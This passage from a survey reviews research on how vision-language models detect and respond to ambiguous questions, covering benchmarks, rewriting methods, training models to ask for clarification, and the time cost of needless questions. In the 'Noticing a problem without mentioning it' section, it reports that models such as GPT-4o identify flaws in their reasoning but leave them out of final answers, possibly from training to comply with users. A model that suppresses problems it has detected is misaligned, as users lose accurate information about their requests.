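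The adjectives clearly led GPT-4o and Molmo to pick one person, but it is less certain that they also determined which person for two of the three categories. For four of the five adjectives in the disability questions, such as "heroic" and "resilient", the stereotyped response is to describe the person in the wheelchair. For five of the six in the ethnicity questions, it is to describe the Black person. A model that ignored the adjectives and always described the person in the wheelchair or the Black person would therefore give the stereotyped response 80% or 83% of the time, respectively.

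The gender questions are a better test because three adjectives point to the man and two to the woman, so always choosing the man would give only 60%. The researchers also found similar patterns on these questions with the 20 real photographs, so the results don't seem to be caused by using generated images. All the adjectives are positive or neutral because negative ones triggered the models' safety refusals. Testoni and colleagues tested only three models on this part and didn't ask people the same questions.

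### Asking models whether a question is ambiguous

A model that gives a single answer may not have detected the other candidates, or it may have detected them and left them out. Chen and colleagues asked four models directly whether questions were ambiguous, using VQ-FocusAmbiguity, the dataset described earlier in which annotators marked every region that a question could be about. They gave the models a definition of this kind of ambiguity and asked for a one-word verdict on each of 5,360 questions, 44% of which were ambiguous.

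Two figures are needed to judge the results. Recall is the share of ambiguous questions that the model calls ambiguous, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clear questions that it calls ambiguous. Chen and colleagues report accuracy $A$ and the overall share of questions called ambiguous, $P$. If $\pi$ is the true share of ambiguous questions and every verdict is usable, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{A + P - (1-\pi)}{2\pi}, \qquad \text{false alarms} = \frac{P - A + (1-\pi)}{2(1-\pi)}.$$

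The last two columns use these formulas:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Called ambiguous | Estimated recall | Estimated false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 67.7% | 63.5% | 85% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 69.6% | 53.3% | 76% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plain | 57.2% | 79.1% | 91% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, step by step | 63.8% | 67.1% | 85% | 53% |
| InternVL2-76B, plain | 55.0% | 28.5% | 31% | 26% |
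| InternVL2-76B, step by step | 56.7% | 27.9% | 33% | 24% |
| Molmo-7B, plain | 38.5% | 99.5% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Molmo-7B, step by step | 56.9% | 48.1% | 56% | 42% |

The estimates are rough. Calling every question ambiguous should score 44%, but Molmo scored 38.5%, so the runs may not have covered exactly the same questions. Some models also gave a few verdicts other than "ambiguous" or "unambiguous".

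GPT-4o did best, but even with step-by-step reasoning it called about a third of the clear questions ambiguous. InternVL2 was no more accurate than a program that always answers "unambiguous", which would score 56%. Plural nouns also hint at the answer without the image, since they appear in 23.8% of the clear questions and only 4.7% of the ambiguous ones.

Step-by-step reasoning helped Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo much more than it helped InternVL2. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the first two were trained to count objects and point to them. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways.

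The dataset's other task is to outline every region the question could be about. The best system combined Molmo, which pointed to each candidate region, with software that turned each point into an outline. It scored 24.3% on a measure that rewards finding each region separately and accurately. A specialized model called GLaMM scored 13.2%, largely because it always outlined only one region.

These scores depend on accurate outlines as well as on finding the candidates. In one case, Molmo pointed to a duck, but the software outlined only its leg.

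### Two mugs or a missing word

Cecchinato and colleagues compared different sources of ambiguity in JAG-D, a set of 480 Japanese instructions to a household robot. Each comes with an image from the robot's point of view. Of the instructions, 248 are clear and 232 are ambiguous, in one of four ways:

- **Same object:** "Pass me the mug" when there are two mugs.
- **Same attribute:** "Pass me the white object" when several objects are white.
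- **Pronoun:** "Put it on the table" when nothing shows what "it" is.
- **Omitted word:** "Pass", with no object. Japanese speakers often leave out words that the listener can infer.

GPT-5.1 wrote the instructions, and two native speakers reviewed and corrected them. Five models then labelled each instruction as ambiguous or not, after seeing a few worked examples. The table gives the false-alarm rate and the recall for each kind of ambiguity:

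| | False alarms | Same object | Same attribute | Pronoun | Omitted word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.6% | 32.8% | 54.5% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.1% | 39.7% | 52.7% | 96.7% | 93.1% |
| LLM-jp VILA | 32.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% | 47.5% | 63.8% |
| Sarashina2 | 92.3% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| EvoVLM-JP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

EvoVLM-JP called every instruction ambiguous, including all the clear ones. It therefore had perfect recall on every kind of ambiguity and would rank as the best model by that measure alone, but a robot that used it would ask for clarification after every instruction. Sarashina2 also called nearly every instruction ambiguous, but when Cecchinato and colleagues removed the worked examples, it switched to calling almost every instruction clear.

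A simple correction is to subtract the false-alarm rate from recall. A model that assigns labels at random then scores about zero, however often it uses the label "ambiguous". For instructions with several objects of the same kind, the difference is 27 points for Qwen3-VL, 26 for Gemma 3, 6 for Sarashina2 and 0 for EvoVLM-JP. For unclear pronouns, it is 91 points for Qwen3-VL.

Cecchinato and colleagues conclude that the models rely on cues in the text and often fail to check how many objects in the image fit the question. A model can flag an unexplained "it" or a missing object without looking at the image, but it has to look to find out whether there are two mugs.

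The prompt may have widened the gap, however, because it defined an instruction as ambiguous if the object "is not clearly identifiable in the image". A model could reasonably classify a mug as clearly identifiable when two are in plain view. The results also varied greatly with the prompt. Without worked examples, Qwen3-VL's recall for instructions that could refer to any of several objects of the same kind was 6.9% with an English prompt and 56.9% with a Japanese one, with false-alarm rates of 3.2% and 16.9% respectively. With both prompts, it caught a much larger share of the unclear pronouns.

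### Finding the candidates or mentioning them

GPT-4o's reasoning about the airplanes suggests that a model can find all the candidates and still leave them out of its answer. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is not Enough*, tested this with five newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs with several cars, and compared four conditions:

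1. The model receives only the question and photograph.
2. It has to list the visible candidates before it answers.
3. It receives a photograph with added visual markings but no further guidance.
4. It receives the markings and a procedure: inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fits, then decide how to respond.

The table shows how often each model listed the alternatives or asked for clarification, as it should have:

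| | Question only | Lists candidates first | Markings | Markings and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 45.1% | 0.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.5% | 44.7% | 9.8% | 91.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0% | 37.0% | 5.0% | 87.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0% | 15.0% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.0% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% |

For every model except Gemini, the markings made little difference until the procedure was added. On photographs with only one candidate, all five models still answered directly at least 99% of the time with the procedure, so it didn't simply make them ask about everything. (Three of the models ran on only 100 of the 457 ambiguous questions.)

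Dai and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence but don't act on it. The results support this for many of the photographs, but the abstract overstates them by saying that models which correctly list the candidates still commit to one answer more than 95% of the time. All five models exceeded 95% when they were asked only the question. When they had to list the candidates first, they committed to one answer in 10% to 85% of cases.

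The procedure also includes an instruction that the model may list alternatives or ask for clarification, which an ordinary question lacks. Some of the improvement may come from this hint about the response the tester wants. Since Dai and colleagues always combined the procedure with markings, the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on an unmarked photograph.

Riedler and colleagues found further evidence that models hold information they don't use. They trained a simple classifier to predict from Qwen3-VL-8B's internal activations whether a question was ambiguous. The classifier was right 93.8% of the time on *AQuA* and 77.2% on a second dataset, ClearVQA, where guessing would score 50%. Yet the model almost never asked for clarification on ClearVQA without special instructions. The classifier may have relied partly on wording, because ClearVQA's ambiguous questions were made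 by removing or blurring details in clear ones.

Pushing models to mention alternatives can make them do so for clear questions too. When Riedler and colleagues combined an explicit instruction with an adjustment to the activations, three models asked for clarification or listed alternatives for 86.4% of ambiguous questions and 66.3% of clear ones. Using the classifier to decide when to encourage this behavior lowered the figures to 73.6% and 17.0%.

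Finding the candidates is also difficult, especially when a model has to find all of them. *Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding* (Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino, 2026) tested 18 models on requests such as "Can you pass me the drink?", each followed by a conversation that gradually narrows the choice. At each step, the prompt asked the model to draw a box around every object the person could still mean, so the instructions gave no reason to leave any out.

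The score combines the share of the model's boxes that are correct with the share of candidates the model finds. The best models, two versions of GPT-5.6, scored 0.649 when several candidates remained, while pairs of annotators scored about 0.94 when compared with each other. Models missed candidates more often than they added wrong ones. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen3-VL, for example, scored 0.542 with 4 billion parameters and 0.543 with 32 billion.

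Some of these errors come from inaccurately drawn boxes. But the GPT-5.6 models scored higher, at 0.721 and 0.763, on a standard test where the text itself refers to several objects, so working out which objects a vague request could mean seems to add to the difficulty.

Both problems are therefore real, and their importance probably depends on the picture. When a picture has a few large objects, most models can describe the alternatives if a procedure calls for it. In a crowded scene, they may miss some candidates even when told to find them all. A tester could distinguish the two problems by asking a model, in separate conversations, how many buses the photograph shows and what color the bus is. If the model counts three buses but still answers "red", it has left out something it could see. A model that counts only one bus first needs to get better at finding them.

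## Asking, rewriting or answering

When a question about an image has several possible readings, a model can ask the user what they meant, answer for every reading, state which reading it has assumed, rewrite the question internally before answering, or just answer. The best choice depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much trouble it would cause.

Suppose a wrong answer would cost the user a minute, and replying to a clarification question would take them ten seconds. If the model guesses wrong with probability $p$, guessing costs $60p$ seconds on average, so asking pays only if $p$ is above 1/6. In general, if a wrong answer costs $w$ and a clarification question costs $c$, asking beats guessing when

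$$p > \frac{c}{w}.$$

In the photograph of two red buses and a blue one, the answer "red" is wrong a third of the time if the user is equally likely to mean any of the three. In a second photograph, one bus fills the foreground, and there is only a 5% chance that the user means one of the two other buses, which are a different color. The table compares four responses to "What color is the bus?" for these photographs. It assumes that describing each extra bus takes 1.5 seconds, saying which bus the answer refers to takes 1 second, and a user who hears about the wrong bus spends 10 seconds asking again.

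| Response | Three equally likely buses | One obvious bus |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 20 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Answer and specify the bus | 7.7 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Describe all three | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Ask which one | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

Describing every bus takes the least time when there are a few likely candidates, but with eight or more it takes longer than asking. If a wrong answer would waste ten minutes instead of one, asking takes less time on average than a bare guess whenever the chance of error is above 1.7%. The example also assumes that the user can reply, but a blind person who doesn't know that there are several buses may need a description before they can say which one they mean.

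Rewriting the question internally takes none of the user's time, but it helps only if the image or common sense favors one reading. Otherwise, changing the question to "What color is the bus on the left?" is still a guess.

People don't always agree on the best response. For *AQuA*, three people per question chose whether to answer directly, list the possibilities or ask for clarification. Their majority choice matched the dataset's recommendation for 98 of 100 questions that called for a direct answer, but for only 64 of 100 that called for a list or clarification. They often disagreed about whether to list or ask when three or four objects fitted the question.

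### Rewriting methods from 2023

*Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* includes a model that rewrites a question to fit a known answer:

1. A network called ViLT combines the photograph with one of the answers that people gave.
2. A text generator called T5 turns the result into a question.
3. A constraint makes the new question include at least one noun phrase from the original.

The constraint keeps the rewritten question on topic. For "Where are the people sitting?" and the answer "park", the model wrote "What kind of park is this?" without the constraint and "Where are the people?" with it. The second rewrite is hardly more specific than the original question. But on a sample of 100, people accepted the answer a rewrite was based on more often than an answer to a different reading, so the rewrites reduced ambiguity on average.

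Because this method starts from an answer, it can't determine which reading the user meant. The paper suggests showing the user the rewritten question, much as a speaker repeats a question from the audience before answering it. The user would then know which reading the model had used.

Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2023), in *Rephrase, Augment, Reason*, introduced a method called RepARe that doesn't need a known answer:

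1. Software extracts keywords from the question, and the multimodal model writes a caption and a line of reasoning about how to answer.
2. The model describes the relevant objects in more detail.
3. Its language component works these details into four new versions of the question, and a separate model removes any that contradict the original.
4. The multimodal model answers the original and the remaining versions, and keeps the answer in which it is most confident.

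RepARe raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points on VQA v2, 6.4 points on A-OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge, and 7.9 points on questions from blind people. Using the answer key to choose the best version of each question would have raised it by up to 9.8, 14.4 and 20.1 points. Those upper limits are partly due to luck, since the model gets up to five attempts at each question.

The model's confidence is also a poor guide to what the user meant. One of the questions refers to "he" when the photograph shows two men. The model may be most confident about the man who is easier to see, even if the user meant the other one. Prasad and colleagues defend rewriting by arguing that clarification takes users' time and that standard benchmarks have no user to reply. The gains from explicit rewrites on the Korean forum questions are not directly comparable, because people had checked those rewrites.

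### Training a model to ask

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, built ClearVQA to test whether models can resolve ambiguity by asking for clarification. They took clear questions from existing datasets and used GPT-4 to make them ambiguous, so they knew the intended meaning of each one. GPT-4 also wrote a reference clarification question for each. They gave GPT-4 captions instead of the images.

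| Kind of ambiguity | What GPT-4 changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | replaces an object with a vague expression | "these umbrella" becomes "them" |
| Underspecified intent | removes what the user wants to know | "in what popular city" becomes "where" |
| Spelling | replaces a word with a similar one | "bears" becomes "beers" |

The dataset has 17,334 training questions and 4,025 test questions. Twelve volunteers checked whether the test questions were truly ambiguous, had a useful clarification question and were plausibly worded. Between 76% and 82% passed, depending on the kind of ambiguity. Riedler and colleagues later found some questions in the dataset that weren't truly ambiguous.

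During the test, GPT-4 plays the user. It compares the model's clarification question with the reference and replies "yes" if they mean the same thing and "no" if they don't. The model can try up to three times. If it never gets a "yes", it discards the conversation and answers the original question directly.

Jian and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 in two stages to produce Ask-LLaVA. They first used supervised fine-tuning on example conversations to teach it to ask about ambiguous questions and answer clear ones. They then used direct preference optimization on pairs of better and worse responses. For an ambiguous question, the better response was a clarification question and the worse one was a direct answer, and for a clear question these were reversed.

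The table gives VQA scores on the ambiguous test questions, as percentages:

| | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 29.3 | 31.9 |
| Ask-LLaVA, first stage | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Ask-LLaVA, both stages | 35.0 | 37.9 |
| Both stages, answering directly | 30.9 | 31.6 |
| Both stages, with a caption instead of a conversation | 32.2 | 33.3 |

When the larger Ask-LLaVA had to answer directly, it did no better than the original LLaVA, so its gain came from the conversation. A caption provided 1.7 of the 6.3 points the conversation added, which suggests that most of the benefit came from learning what the user meant. RepARe scored 34.4 on the same test.

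The larger model improved by 9.3 points on misspelled questions and 4.5 points on those with underspecified intent. But if a photograph shows two bears on a rock, a model shouldn't need to ask whether "beers" means "bears", because it could correct the mistake and answer. The VQA score has no penalty for the extra question.

Jian and colleagues also mixed the ambiguous questions with an equal number of clear ones to test when the models asked for clarification. Precision is the share of a model's clarification requests that respond to ambiguous questions, and recall is the share of ambiguous questions for which it requests clarification. Because the two sets are the same size, the false-alarm rate, or the share of clear questions for which the model requests clarification, is recall × (1/precision − 1).

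| | Precision | Recall | Estimated false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.88 | 0.33 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.44 | 19% |
| Ask-LLaVA-13B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4% |

Ask-LLaVA rarely asked without a reason, but it still failed to ask about 46% of the ambiguous questions.

### What the simulated user leaves untested

A user who can only say "yes" or "no" can't answer "Which bus?", the obvious question to ask about the three buses. The model has to guess which bus the user means and ask whether that is right. If the three buses are equally likely, this takes 1.7 questions on average instead of one. After each "no", the model needs a new guess, and Jian and colleagues note that their models seldom came up with one. The simulated user also never gives an unclear reply or loses patience.

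GPT-4 wrote the test's ambiguous questions by removing details from clear ones written by people, so a model could learn to tell the two kinds apart partly by style. The details it removed may also differ from those that real users leave out.

A smaller test used 400 ambiguous questions that people had written for VQA v2. The larger Ask-LLaVA's recall fell to 0.41, and asking raised its score by 4.4 points instead of 6.3. The test had no unambiguous questions, so it doesn't show how often the model would ask needlessly. It is also uncertain what the original users meant, because volunteers inferred this from the answer key.

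For *IRIS* (2026), ten people wrote 500 questions about the same 50 images, with ambiguous questions for 40 of the images and clear ones for the other 10. Two of them asked about a mug in a picture with two mugs. Having people write the questions avoids GPT-4's style, but people who set out to write an ambiguous question may still phrase it differently from a user who hasn't noticed the second mug.

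### Noticing a problem without mentioning it

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested whether models point out problems that nobody has asked about. Their test set, RUMS, has 654 instructions with a hidden flaw:

- **Missing object** (142 items): the instruction refers to something that isn't in the scene.
- **Referential ambiguity** (82): it says to put away "the computer" when there are several.
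- **Contradiction** (272): it relies on conflicting facts, such as two different brands for one lipstick on a web page.
- **Impossible or dangerous goal** (158): the scene makes the request unworkable or unsafe.

They gave models each instruction as it was, and separately asked a yes/no question about the flaw, such as whether the instruction could refer to several things. The table shows how often the models identified the flaw:

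| | All flaws, unprompted | All flaws, asked directly | Ambiguity, unprompted | Ambiguity, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.5% | 83.5% | 37.8% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 65.1% | 37.0% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5% | 43.0% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 16.7% | 61.2% | 14.6% | 82.9% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary skills but don't use them unprompted. The direct questions are weak evidence for this, because every instruction is flawed, so all the questions in a category have the same right answer. A program that always said "yes" would score 100% on ambiguity and 54% overall. Qwen2.5-VL seems to have favored "no", since it scored 96.5% on missing objects, where "no" is right, and 3.3% on contradictions, where "yes" is right. The evidence for o3 is stronger, because it scored at least 75% in every category.

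In a second experiment, the models were asked to reason step by step, and a judge graded the reasoning and the final answer separately. GPT-4o's reasoning identified the flaw in 40.9% of cases, but its final answer did so in only 17.7%. The gap was 14.5 percentage points for o3 and almost zero for the open models.

Most of the gap came from contradictions, where it was 37.5 points for GPT-4o and 34.9 for o3. For referential ambiguity, it was 12.3 points for GPT-4o and 1.2 for o3, a difference of one item out of 82. Yan and colleagues suggest that training models to comply with users leads them to suppress problems they detect. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and the request for a separate final answer may have led the models to leave the problem out of that answer.

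Yan and colleagues then tried two prompts, one that allowed a clarification question and one that required it. A response counted as a success if it was a relevant question or a correct answer.

| | Asked when allowed | Success when allowed | Success when required |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.8% | 32.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 58.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3% | 53.4% | 62.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.1% | 80.3% | 66.9% |

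Requiring a question helped o3 and GPT-4o greatly, but the requirement also told them something was missing. Every instruction in RUMS is flawed, so the benchmark can't penalize needless questions, and under the same prompt the models would also ask a question in response to every clear request. A milder prompt, which told the models to be cautious and point out problems, raised both models' overall success by about 15 points. It didn't help with ambiguous instructions, on which GPT-4o's success fell by 6.5 points.

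*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) reports a similar gap for text-only questions. Su and Cardie asked ten models to answer 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions from an existing dataset and, separately, to judge whether each question was ambiguous. An ambiguous example is "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version.

| | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions |
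|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

GPT-4o called ambiguous questions ambiguous 80.3% of the time but almost never acted on the ambiguity (0.5%). Its ability to recognize ambiguity was much weaker than the 80.3% suggests, because it also called most of the clear questions ambiguous, as well as 65.4% of rewrites that specified a single reading. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones.

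The models rarely asked for clarification, partly because their task was to answer the question. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made most of them ask less often, although a passage about Annie can't show which film the user means.

### Learning which response to give

Newer models also rarely ask for clarification. On the *AQuA* questions that called for it, GPT-5 asked 0.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.9%. When the prompt explained the possible responses, the rates rose to 4.8% and 30.1%. In *Clarify or Answer* (2026), a model given only a prompt answered most ambiguous questions directly and incorrectly. A version trained with reinforcement learning asked relevant questions, which sometimes resolved the ambiguity.

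*AQuA* also has a training set, which its builders used to teach the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B all the recommended responses. They first trained it on examples and then used reinforcement learning. A response of the right kind earned a reward of 1, or 0.7 if it misdescribed the image, and any other response earned 0. The table shows how often models gave the recommended kind of response:

| | Clear question | Meaning obvious from image | Few candidates: list | Many candidates: ask |
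|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5, with responses explained | 94.6% | 59.0% | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen, trained on examples | 99.6% | 92.2% | 61.3% | 82.1% |
| Qwen, after reinforcement learning | 99.6% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 86.3% |

GPT-5's score of 0.7% in the second column understates its performance. Those questions need a direct answer, but the scoring seems to require the model to explain how it inferred the question's meaning, for example by saying that "this" refers to the hot dog. A user would probably be satisfied with an answer that only listed the toppings.

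After training, Qwen almost never asked needless questions about clear requests. But reinforcement learning lowered its score on questions whose meaning was obvious from the image, and some of its errors on these questions were needless lists or requests for clarification. In one case, the question was evidently about a cat's eyes, but the model also described the eyes of a sculpture.

The test may also be easier than ordinary use. Software chose images with one large, central object for questions that called for a direct answer, two or three for a list, and at least five for a clarification question. A model could therefore learn to choose a response by counting these objects. The trained models did about as well on photographs from another collection, but those questions were produced by the same procedure.

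### The cost of needless questions

Riedler and colleagues measured this drawback directly. On ClearVQA, a prompt alone made Qwen3-VL-8B ask for clarification on 44% of ambiguous questions, and adding an adjustment to its activations raised this to 92%. As described earlier, the combination also produced many needless questions and lists, but a classifier greatly reduced them.

These tests use equal numbers of clear and ambiguous questions, so they understate how much time needless clarifying questions would waste in practice. If only 3.7% of questions were ambiguous, the share that Chen and colleagues found in existing datasets, 1,000 questions would include 37 ambiguous ones and 963 clear ones. The table applies the published rates to this mix, using the times from the bus example. Each useful clarifying question saves 10 seconds on average if a wrong answer wastes a minute, or 190 seconds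 if it wastes ten minutes. Each needless one wastes 10 seconds.

| | Useful questions | Needless questions | Net time, one-minute mistakes | Net time, ten-minute mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-LLaVA-13B | 20 | 34 | 2 minutes lost | 58 minutes saved |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 16 | 178 | 27 minutes lost | 21 minutes saved |
| Riedler and colleagues' classifier | 27 | 164 | 23 minutes lost | 58 minutes saved |
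| Always asking | 37 | 963 | 154 minutes lost | 43 minutes lost |

The rates come from different tests, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. Riedler and colleagues' figures also include lists, which may take less of the user's time than clarifying questions. If each mistake wasted one minute of the user's time, Ask-LLaVA would break even when about 6% of users' questions were ambiguous, and the classifier when about 19% were.
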